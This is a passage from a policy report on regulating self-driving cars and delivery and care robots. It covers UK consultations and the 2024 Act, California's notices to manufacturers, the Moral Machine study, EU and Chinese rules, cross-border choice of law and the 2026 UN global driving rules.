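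In their third and last consultation, which ran from December 2020 to March 2021, the commissions asked the broader question of how safe a self-driving car must be. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), an analysis of the replies, shows another split. Of 89 respondents, 25 percent wanted a car to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, 27 percent wanted it to be safer than the average driver, and 6 percent wanted it to be as safe as a driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault. The remaining 43 percent chose none of these. The average-driver standard is the least demanding, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

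Respondents agreed more about who should decide. Of 82 respondents, 59 (72 percent) thought the transport minister, advised by a specialist regulator, should judge whether a vehicle is safe enough to drive itself. The Faculty of Advocates, which represents Scottish barristers, saw this as a policy decision that accountable politicians should make on behalf of the public. Opponents worried that a minister would give in to pressure unrelated to safety, and two professional bodies cited decisions about Britain's smart motorways as a warning. Another law firm suggested a minister who departs from the regulator's advice should have to explain why in public.

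Robohub's 2014 tunnel poll found the reverse, with more agreement about the car's behaviour than about who should decide. But the consultation's respondents agreed that a minister should decide, rather than Parliament, and they were again mostly organisations with an interest in the subject.

The commissions' final report of January 2022 recommended that the minister publish a safety standard. The Automated Vehicles Act, which Parliament passed in May 2024, requires the minister to write a statement of safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. Parliament rejected the average driver as the measure, although slightly more respondents had preferred it. It left the minister to decide whether to demand more than this minimum and what the standard means in practice.

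### The draft of June 2026

The Department for Transport began by collecting evidence between June and September 2025. Its summary, *Automated vehicles* (2026), lists 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. Eleven of these were safety and road user groups, nine were insurers and seven were vehicle makers or developers. None was classed as a disability group, even though the danger to disabled pedestrians had been one of the main worries in 2018. A few respondents asked for more democratic scrutiny of how the principles would apply.

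The department also commissioned six public workshops in three places. Participants moderately supported the careful and competent standard, and supported it more once they understood that it is stricter than average driving. Many found the phrase ambiguous. They tended to explain it by describing good driving, such as anticipating hazards, rather than by naming an acceptable number of crashes. One suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark, and others liked the idea.

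The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper published on 17 June 2026, proposes a safety standard "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level that the Act allows. The department argued that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that setting one would delay cars that might save lives. It also wanted to match a planned UN regulation that uses the same standard. Some respondents had called this unambitious for a machine that never gets tired or distracted. A minister thus proposed how much risk to accept in return for earlier deployment, which is partly a value choice.

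The department also rejected a numerical target, because early fleets will be too small to test one. Britain has roughly one road death for every 200 million miles driven. A self-driving fleet that was exactly as dangerous would still have about a 5 percent chance (e⁻³) of covering 600 million miles without a death. A fleet would therefore need to drive about that far without a death before anyone could be 95 percent confident that it was safer on this measure. The department cites research by Waymo, an American operator of driverless taxis, which found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million miles. Injuries are more common than deaths, so comparing them takes fewer miles, but a small British trial won't come close to even 56.7 million.

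So the draft describes behaviour instead, in ten principles. The first is that a self-driving car should drive "in accordance with traffic laws and the Highway Code", which covers speed limits, signs, road markings and temporary restrictions. Others concern hazards, predictable driving, vulnerable road users and the emergency services. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect.

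### Have the three questions been answered?

The table sets the replies from the first consultation beside the draft principles.

| May the car... | Replies to the 2018 paper | Draft of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| mount the pavement for an emergency vehicle? | 70 of 124 in favour | No mention of pavements; follow the Highway Code and respond safely to emergency services |
| mount it to avoid a collision? | 64 of 124 in favour | No mention of pavements; follow the Highway Code and minimise harm |
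| mount it to keep traffic moving? | 46 of 124 in favour | No mention of pavements; follow the Highway Code |
| exceed the speed limit slightly? | About 60 on each side | Comply with speed limits |
| edge through pedestrians at some risk to them? | About 60 of 125 strongly against, about 30 in favour | No mention of edging; be considerate around pedestrians |

Speeding comes closest to a clear answer. The draft makes no exception for the police margin, and under its tenth principle, any human drivers a maker uses for comparison should be ones who follow traffic rules. So a maker can't defend a car that does 34 mph in a 30 mph zone by showing that careful people often do the same. There is still some room for dispute, because under the Act a car travels legally if its risk of breaking a traffic rule is acceptably low, even if it isn't zero. That probably excuses an occasional error more easily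 than a car deliberately set to speed.

For pavements, the draft relies on the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road rules. Under the Code, drivers should keep off the pavement except to reach property or in an emergency, and should avoid mounting the kerb when they make way for an emergency vehicle. Read literally, this allows a car to mount the pavement in some emergencies but discourages it in the case that most respondents accepted. But the Code was written for people, who can see that the pavement is empty and that the ambulance has no other way through. "Emergency" also has the open texture that Hart found in all general rules. Nearly eight years after the consultation, a developer who wants to know whether to program the manoeuvre still has to interpret advice for human drivers.

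Edging is even harder to find in the draft. A car that deliberately puts a pedestrian at risk to save time would be unlikely to satisfy the principles on minimising risk and protecting vulnerable road users, but one that creeps forward, stops well short of anybody and signals what it is doing might satisfy all ten. The draft appears to rule out the version that shocked people in 2018 and leave the decision on the milder one to the maker and whoever approves the vehicle.

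### A car that nobody could ticket

In September 2025 police in San Bruno, a city south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo taxi make an illegal U-turn. They stopped the car but couldn't issue a ticket, because there was no driver to give it to. The ban on the turn was clear and covered the taxi, but California's procedure for moving offences was written for cars with a human driver.

In 2024, California's legislature had already passed a law to fix this, Assembly Bill 1777, but it took effect only on 1 July 2026. Police can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which has to report it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The law sets no fine for the notice. The department's real power comes from granting permits, since a company that loses its permit has to take its cars off the road.

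A notice to the manufacturer may be more useful than an ordinary ticket. Fining a human driver is supposed to make that driver more careful. When a driverless car makes an illegal turn, every car with the same software may do the same at that junction, so the priority is to find and correct the fault. A large company might also ignore a small fine. But the public expects people and companies to face the same rules, and a driver who is fined for an illegal U-turn may reasonably resent a company that only has to file a report.

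In 2018, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission proposed that a company should be responsible for each self-driving system and answer to a regulator for its traffic offences, while the person in the driving seat would not be liable for them. Most respondents agreed, and the 2024 Act follows the same general approach. Britain has been slower than California in that its full framework isn't yet in force. But it decided who would be responsible before allowing driverless cars into general use, whereas California let driverless taxis onto its streets first.

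### Leaving the rules to ministers

Delegated rules are the usual remedy for laws that lag behind technology, because a minister can revise them as the machines change. Many respondents to the commissions' third paper wanted this flexibility. But the British example shows that the first set of rules may still be slow to arrive. Two years passed between the Act and the draft principles, and the full framework should arrive about nine years after the original consultation. Delegation saves time mostly later, when the minister can amend the principles without a new act of Parliament.

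Delegating the safety principles to a separate statement weakens their link to voters. Unlike a typical delegated rule, the statement binds the minister more directly than the manufacturer. He must have "particular regard" to it when he decides whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. Parliament has to approve the statement, but it normally accepts or rejects such texts as a whole. A member who supports nine principles but objects to the one on speed limits can't put a different wording to a vote. She can only threaten to vote against all ten, and rejecting them would leave the country without any principles.

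Consultation makes up for some of this, since anyone may reply and the department has to read the answers. But replying takes time and knowledge, which insurers and carmakers have and most pedestrians don't. The 15 individuals who answered in 2025 didn't have the equal say that the legitimacy argument requires. Neither did the people in the workshops, who could discuss the standard but not vote on it. A minister who weighs all these views fairly may write a better rule than Parliament would. That is a reason to trust the minister's judgment, but it would apply equally to a wise official nobody had elected.

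It would be better to keep the value choices in the statute and leave the details to the minister. Parliament could vote on whether a car may expose pedestrians to any risk of injury to save time, and whether it may mount the pavement for an ambulance. The minister could then set the maximum speed on the pavement, perhaps the 5 km/h that the bus operators suggested, and change it when better sensors arrive. Germany's essential-matters doctrine supports this division. The boundary between values and details won't always be obvious, because the speed limit is technically a detail, but a car on the pavement is much more dangerous to someone with a pushchair at 30 km/h than at 5 km/h.

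The same method would suit care robots. A short act could decide whether a patient's wishes come before her doctor's advice, and a minister could specify how long the robot waits before it brings Emma a second glass. If Parliament only gave the minister power to make "appropriate provision" for care robots, he could decide the main question himself, and few voters would notice.

### Trials, review dates and software updates

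A trial permit lets a company run a small number of vehicles under supervision before the general rules are ready. It addresses the first half of Collingridge's dilemma by producing facts while the technology is still easy to change. A year of trials in Leeds could show how often a driverless car blocks an ambulance and whether it could usually have used a side road. A regulator can also withdraw a permit quickly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, about three weeks after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

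Trials are less useful for settling questions of value. They can't show whether delaying ten ambulances is worse than injuring one pedestrian. The people on the pavement also never agreed to take part. And once a city's residents depend on driverless taxis, the city will find it harder to ban them, whatever the results show, so the company may have won much of the argument before the legislature debates it.

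A review date obliges the legislature or the minister to reconsider a rule after a fixed time. Under the 2024 Act, the minister must report every year on how self-driving vehicles perform, including whether they meet the safety principles. That should make a bad rule harder to ignore, but it doesn't oblige anybody to change it. A stricter version makes the rule expire unless Parliament renews it, but then somebody has to choose what happens on expiry. In an evenly split Parliament, that choice could matter more than the original vote, because a deadlock would let the rule lapse. Pedestrians would benefit if the lapsed rule had allowed cars to mount the pavement, and manufacturers would benefit if it had banned them from doing so.

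Software updates address the other half of the dilemma, since they make a machine's behaviour much easier to change after millions of people have bought it. If Parliament decided in 2030 that cars must never edge towards pedestrians, makers could in principle alter every car within weeks. This weakens the case for settling everything before the first sale and fits Collingridge's own advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct.

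However, changing a learned behaviour can be harder than changing a number. Propelmee, a developer that replied to the 2018 paper, described systems that learn to drive from human corrections as "inherently inscrutable", so an engineer may have no single line of code to edit. Makers may also stop supporting older cars. Oxbotica, another developer, asked whether the law would require companies to update all their machines forever. Respondents in 2025 were still asking what should happen to vehicles too old to receive updates.

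Sustrans, a charity that promotes walking and cycling, feared in 2018 that self-driving cars would lead councils to put up more guard rails and remove cycle lanes. If that happens, a later software update could make the cars give way more often, but councils would still have to remove the guard rails.

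## Different countries, different rules

Germany's ban on weighing lives by age does not apply in Switzerland. A company that sells self-driving cars in forty countries may face forty sets of rules, and a critic can fairly ask how law could be the proper guide to a moral question if the answer changes when a car crosses a border.

The legitimacy argument is compatible with different rules in different countries, though, because it rests on an equal say, and Swiss voters had no say in the German rule. If the two publics rank values differently and both vote fairly, their cars ought to behave differently. One or both countries may have chosen the wrong rule, but a fair vote within one country can go wrong too. Differences between countries are a bigger problem for people who want a law mainly for uniformity.

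This reply assumes that a country is the right group to hold the vote. People can't settle that by voting, because they would first have to know who may vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. National borders work tolerably for Emma's drink, which affects hardly anyone outside her house, but less well for machines that travel.

### Forty million answers

The best-known evidence that public opinion differs between countries comes from the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016 that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. In each dilemma, visitors chose whether the car would stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill the other. Each session had one entirely random dilemma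 and twelve that compared characters by gender, age, fitness, social status, species or number. The program also randomly varied who would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

For each feature, the researchers calculated how much more often people spared characters with it than characters without it. The difference between young and elderly characters was 0.49. Since one group always dies, the young survived about 74.5 percent of the time and the elderly 25.5 percent, averaged over everything else in the scenes. Only three preferences were this strong: for young people over the elderly, for humans over animals, and for larger groups over smaller ones.

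"The Moral Machine Experiment" sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters with similar answers. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries, and the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the others, and stronger in the Southern cluster. People in the Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

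Most of these differences are in how strong a preference is, so they needn't lead to different laws. If 60 percent of one country and 80 percent of another want cars to spare children first, both parliaments can pass the same law. The study is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem that cars need different rules in every culture.

The preference for sparing pedestrians who cross legally was moderate and about equally strong in all three clusters, but it varied between individual countries. It was stronger in richer countries and in those that score higher on an index of the rule of law. Awad and colleagues presume that people in places with weaker institutions are used to seeing others break rules without punishment. A simpler reason may also be that in a city with few safe crossings, walking into traffic can be the only way to reach the bus stop. The study's correlations between moral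 choices and national or cultural measures are moderate, from about 0.3 to 0.5 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, but they are still a reason not to copy rules from one country to another. Germany's statute leaves open whether a car may prefer to hit a jaywalker, and a German court's answer might suit Munich much better than Lagos.

Visitors to the website chose to take part, so the sample may not match any country's population. Awad and colleagues are somewhat reassured that their clusters resemble cultural groupings other researchers had already found. The resemblance gives some support to the comparison between countries, but it can't show what most people in any one country think. If mostly young, technically minded people had taken part in every country, the clusters could still look right while every national figure was off in the same direction. The scenes were also unrealistic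 because there was never any doubt about who everyone was or who would die.

In 2020 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray raised a different objection, that the website forced people to discriminate because it offered no way to say that the car should ignore age or gender. When Bigman and Gray added an option to treat the two sides equally, most of their respondents chose it. If they are right, Germany's ban on weighing personal characteristics may not go against public opinion after all.

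The Moral Machine team followed up in 2020 with answers from 70,000 people in 42 countries to three versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save five. People in every country ranked the three versions in the same order of acceptability, but the share who approved of each sacrifice varied. As in the team's earlier results, countries leaned the same way but differed in how strongly. The data came from the same website, so this isn't an independent check.

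### What the law says in different places

Outside Germany, Europe's main rule on dilemma crashes is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). When a risk to one life or another is unavoidable, it forbids any weighting "on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". Like Germany's Mercedes rule, it also stops makers from putting a car's occupants first. It is a delegated rule in this report's terms, because the European Commission made it under a power granted by a 2019 regulation that the European Parliament and the member states' ministers passed.

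The rule applies directly in all EU countries, so France has the same crash clauses as Germany, although the Moral Machine put the two in different clusters. France's own main text, an ordinance of 2021, covers who is criminally responsible while the car drives itself. The government made it under a power from parliament, so it too is a delegated rule.

The European crash clauses carry over Germany's wording, along with its uncertainty about numbers. They don't mention how many people are at risk, so whether that should count remains an open question in all 27 countries. They do require the maker to take road users' vulnerability into account. This presumably refers to physical exposure, such as a cyclist's lack of a metal shell, but a frail pensioner is vulnerable too, and giving her extra protection looks very much like weighing a personal characteristic.

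So far the rule has covered few cars. It applies to automated parking and to vehicles on fixed routes or in defined areas. Under a special scheme, a maker can register no more than 1,500 vehicles of a type each year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds safety requirements so that this cap can be lifted for automated parking, but it does not change the crash clauses.

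California regulates permission and responsibility. The legislature enacted the statute on notices to manufacturers, while the Department of Motor Vehicles sets the permit rules under delegated powers. The department's 2018 rules required a maker to certify that its car would obey traffic law except when breaking it was necessary to make the occupants or other road users safer. That gives a car more freedom to cross a solid line than it has in Germany, where a human supervisor has to approve the manoeuvre. But California appears to have no counterpart to the German clause on whom a car may favour, so the maker decides whom to favour, and a jury may judge that decision if somebody sues.

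China's science ministry issued ethics guidelines for driving automation on 23 July 2025 through a national sub-committee on AI ethics (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Science and Technology released Guidelines on Ethics for Driving Automation*, 2025). In an unavoidable accident, the system should respect life and look for ways to minimise harm, giving priority to human life both inside and outside the car (Li, *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving*, 2025). The most advanced systems should be at least as safe overall as human drivers, and the logic behind their decisions should be highly consistent (Bird & Bird, *China TMT Bi-monthly Update*, 2025).

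China is preparing a mandatory national standard for autonomous driving systems. Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) reported in June that the industry ministry had finished drafting the standard and was seeking approval. S&P Global's *Mainland China drafts mandatory safety standards for autonomous driving systems* gives 1 July 2027 as the planned start date.

| Place | Text | Kind of rule | Whom may the car favour? |
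|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Road Traffic Act, section 1e(2) | Enacted law | Nobody for personal characteristics; numbers unclear |
| France and the rest of the EU | Commission regulation, 2022 | Delegated rule | The same, and occupants may not come first |
| Britain | Safety principles, 2026 | Draft, under a delegated power | No ranking of people; minimise harm |
| California | Statute of 2024 and permit rules | Enacted law and delegated rules | No ranking of people |
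| China | Ethics guidelines, 2025 | Guideline | No known ranking of people; minimise harm |

These texts differ more in who wrote them and how much they leave to the manufacturer than in what they require a car to do. None is known to require a car to save the young or the well-off, whatever visitors to the Moral Machine preferred.

### Robots on the pavement

Delivery robots, wheeled boxes that bring meals and parcels along the pavement, raise the boundary problem within a single country. The value choice is between cheap deliveries, which are especially useful to people who can't easily go out, and pavement space for people with wheelchairs or pushchairs.

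In December 2017 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors restricted the robots to testing under permits, with no more than nine in the city. In 2020, by contrast, Pennsylvania's legislature allowed robots weighing up to 550 pounds unloaded to travel along pavements at up to 12 mph, which is faster than most people run. Elected representatives enacted both rules.

It is less clear whether state or local voters should decide. People in Pittsburgh have to step around the robots there, but most of the legislators who voted on Pennsylvania's law represent other places. Such state laws often limit what a city may add. Delivery companies prefer one state rule to dozens of local ones, and a small town may not have anyone with the time to write its own. Still, a robot that never leaves a neighbourhood affects few people outside it, and local voters know how wide their pavements are. The case for a state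 rule is stronger for protections that everyone needs, such as a duty to make way for a wheelchair.

Delivery robots don't yet have a worldwide category. UN expert groups concluded in June 2026 that the robots might need one in future, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

### A car that crosses the border

Suppose Anna, a Swiss citizen, lives in Basel and owns a self-driving car made in California. Some of its software runs on a server in Ireland. The car takes her into Germany, where it may have to choose between endangering her and endangering Marek, a tourist from Poland.

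Kolt and colleagues list several places whose law an AI system might follow, including where it operates, where its servers are, and where its developer, its deployer, its user and the people it affects are located. Each choice gives a different group of voters a say in what the system does.

| Law that the car follows | Who has a vote on it | Who has none |
|---|---|---|
| Place of operation (Germany) | German citizens, including most local pedestrians | Anna and Marek |
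| Servers (Ireland) | Irish citizens | Anna, Marek and German road users |
| Developer (California) | Citizens in California, including many of the firm's staff | Anna, Marek and German road users |
| User (Switzerland) | Anna | Marek and German road users |
| Home of the person affected (Poland) | Marek | Anna and German road users |

Server location is the weakest basis for choosing which country's law applies. Companies choose sites for data centres by the price of electricity and land, and it would be absurd for Irish law to decide whether Emma gets her whisky in England because her robot's software runs in Dublin.

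If the law of the developer's country applied, the developer could build one car for the whole world. But that country's voters would then set the rules everywhere the car drives, and a firm that disliked those rules could move its headquarters. The user's law would let Anna keep the rules she voted for, as she might keep her own ethical knob. But a German pedestrian would then face Swiss rules from one car and French rules from the next, with no vote on either. The deployer's law would raise the same problem if a taxi company owned the car.

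The people affected seem to have the best claim, since they may be the ones who die. Kolt and colleagues refer to where those people are located, which in a car crash is the place of operation. If the rules depended instead on where people come from, the car would have to determine that Marek is Polish in the half second before impact, and then treat him differently from the German beside him. That would be hard to reconcile with a ban on weighing personal characteristics.

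The place of operation is therefore the best candidate for cars, although it leaves Anna and Marek without a vote. Most of the people a car endangers each day live there, and everyone on the road can expect the same behaviour from every car. Visitors already accept local speed limits that they never voted on. European courts take a similar approach after an accident. Under a 2007 EU regulation known as Rome II, they normally apply the law of the country where the harm occurred when deciding compensation, and they take local rules of safety and conduct into account even when another country's law applies.

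Switching a car's ethical settings at the border would have odd results. Suppose Swiss law let Anna set the smooth version of the ethical knob to 0.6 in her own favour, while German law capped it at 0.5. If swerving has a 50 percent chance of killing her and driving on has a 70 percent chance of killing a pedestrian, her car would drive on in Basel but swerve in the same situation ten minutes later in Germany, so she might reasonably want a warning before she crosses the border.

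Adapting to each country's rules is technically manageable, at least for a car that always knows where it is. Kolt and colleagues suggest combining location data with a regularly updated store of each country's rules. It is more complicated legally, because European law treats traffic rules and crash clauses differently. The Commission's regulation requires a car to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates, so those change at the border. The crash clauses are conditions for approving the car, so a maker builds them in before the sale, and they may stay the same wherever the car goes.

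Somebody also has to choose between the candidate laws, and Kolt and colleagues list legislators, courts, developers and users as possibilities. A developer free to choose could pick whichever law suited its existing software, and so regain the power that the legitimacy argument denies it. Legislators and courts are the better choice, but two countries' legislatures may both claim authority over the same car.

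### Laws without free elections

The legitimacy argument doesn't support the laws of a state without free elections, because people have no equal say in the law if they can't vote out the people who make it. Kolt and colleagues also tie the public legitimacy of law to democracies under the rule of law.

China has no competitive national elections, so its ethics guidelines would lack this kind of legitimacy even if the national legislature turned them into a statute. Gong Ke, a member of the sub-committee behind the guidelines, said that the technology must "fully consider the public's values and ethical concerns" (Wang and Liu, 2025, *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation*). Officials who listen carefully may well write good rules, but considering people's values isn't the same as letting them decide, as with the survey about Annie's medicine.

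A self-driving car should obey traffic lights in China even though the law there isn't made democratically. Everyone at a junction needs to know who goes first, whoever made the rule, and a car that ignored red lights because nobody had voted for them would endanger people. An undemocratic state's law can also be right on its merits. For example, a rule that gives priority to life both inside and outside the car is defensible whether or not anybody voted for it.

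A manufacturer doesn't gain the right to decide just because an unelected government lacks it, since nobody elected the firm either. When a value choice mainly affects one person, as with Emma's drink, it is better to let her choose, because her consent carries an authority that neither the state nor the firm has. Where strangers are at risk, the maker could look for a rule that each of them has some reason to accept, such as treating all lives alike, and publish it so that others can object. Such a rule is a weaker basis for the robot's behavior than a fair vote, but a stronger one than an order from an unelected government.

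Harmful laws are the harder problem. Suppose a government that does not hold free elections orders care robots to report patients who criticise it. On Christiano's view, even a democratic legislature would have no authority to do that. The robot's maker may also refuse more readily than it could in a democracy, where the exception for unjust laws is kept narrow so that makers do not overrule voters. In practice, the maker may have to choose between obeying and leaving the market, and if it leaves, a less scrupulous competitor may sell the robot instead.

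Many states fall somewhere between the two kinds. They may hold real elections without a free press, or hold an otherwise fair national vote that excludes a minority. The argument applies to their laws only in part, and less on questions that concern the people shut out. A robot maker is badly placed to grade countries, particularly when a low grade would save it money.

### Rules made in Geneva

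States can avoid conflicts like the one over Anna's car by agreeing on common rules. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards in Geneva voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum held two votes on matching texts because the rules belong to two older agreements with different members.

More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in the first vote and approved the rules unanimously. Each member of this agreement accepts cars that another member has approved, without checking them again. The United States, Canada and China don't belong to it, but they were among 13 countries that added the same rules to a 1998 agreement. That agreement doesn't require members to accept each other's approvals, and its rules take effect in a country only after that country puts them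 into its own law. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the American delegate said her government intended to publish the draft for public comment.

Under the 1958 agreement the regulation is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July. Unless more than one fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect on about 30 January 2027. With 62 parties, 13 objections would stop it. News reports that the world had "adopted" the rules in June were therefore partly right. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said they would take effect in about a month, which was too early.

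The rules are more about the evidence a maker must provide than about how its car behaves. A maker must run an audited safety system, show that its car poses no unreasonable risk, record data and keep monitoring its cars on the road. The delegates chose this approach over fixed pass-or-fail tests. WAM reports that the car must also drive at least as well as a competent human and obey traffic rules. None of these published summaries mentions dilemma crashes. If countries still decide in their own traffic law when a car may mount the pavement, an agreement like this does fairly little damage to self-government.

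But it does settle one value choice, how safe is safe enough. Britain shows that this choice can be made far from voters. Its transport department cited the planned UN regulation in support of the lowest standard that the 2024 Act allows, so officials and industry experts in Geneva helped set a standard that members of Parliament thought they had left to a minister.

Voters have only indirect influence on these negotiations. They elect a parliament, which may choose a government, which sends officials to a working party. CTV News describes the forum as bringing together dozens of countries, carmakers and technology companies, and the international association of carmakers addressed the sessions that prepared the text. Voters' influence is even less direct in the EU, because the member states take a common position. A paper from the Council of the EU lists the regulation just after one on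 liquid hydrogen, at the end of a long series of changes to existing rules on parts such as brakes and lamps, where few voters are likely to have noticed it.

Undemocratic governments also help to write the rules. China is vice-chair of the working party responsible, whose secretary called China's part "significant and constructive" in an interview with Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency (*UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026). This doesn't by itself make the rules illegitimate in Germany or Japan, because a party to the 1958 agreement isn't bound by rules it objects to. A country's parliament can press the government to refuse the rules but can't amend them, and its carmakers could lose easy access to foreign markets if the government refuses.

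The crash clauses in the EU's 2022 regulation may also apply in Northern Ireland, whose people have had no members in the European Parliament since Britain left the EU. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* classed the regulation as within the scope of the Northern Ireland Protocol, under which some EU rules on goods apply there. If the clauses do apply, they bind carmakers that sell in Northern Ireland.

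Common rules won't remove all the variation either. China's draft standard covers the core of the UN text but adds more detailed requirements, including standard test scenes and user training. The shared wording also needs interpreting, and the working party was still reviewing a guidance document on it in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A parliament that wants its own voters to decide what "unreasonable risk" means has until the end of January to ask its government to object.
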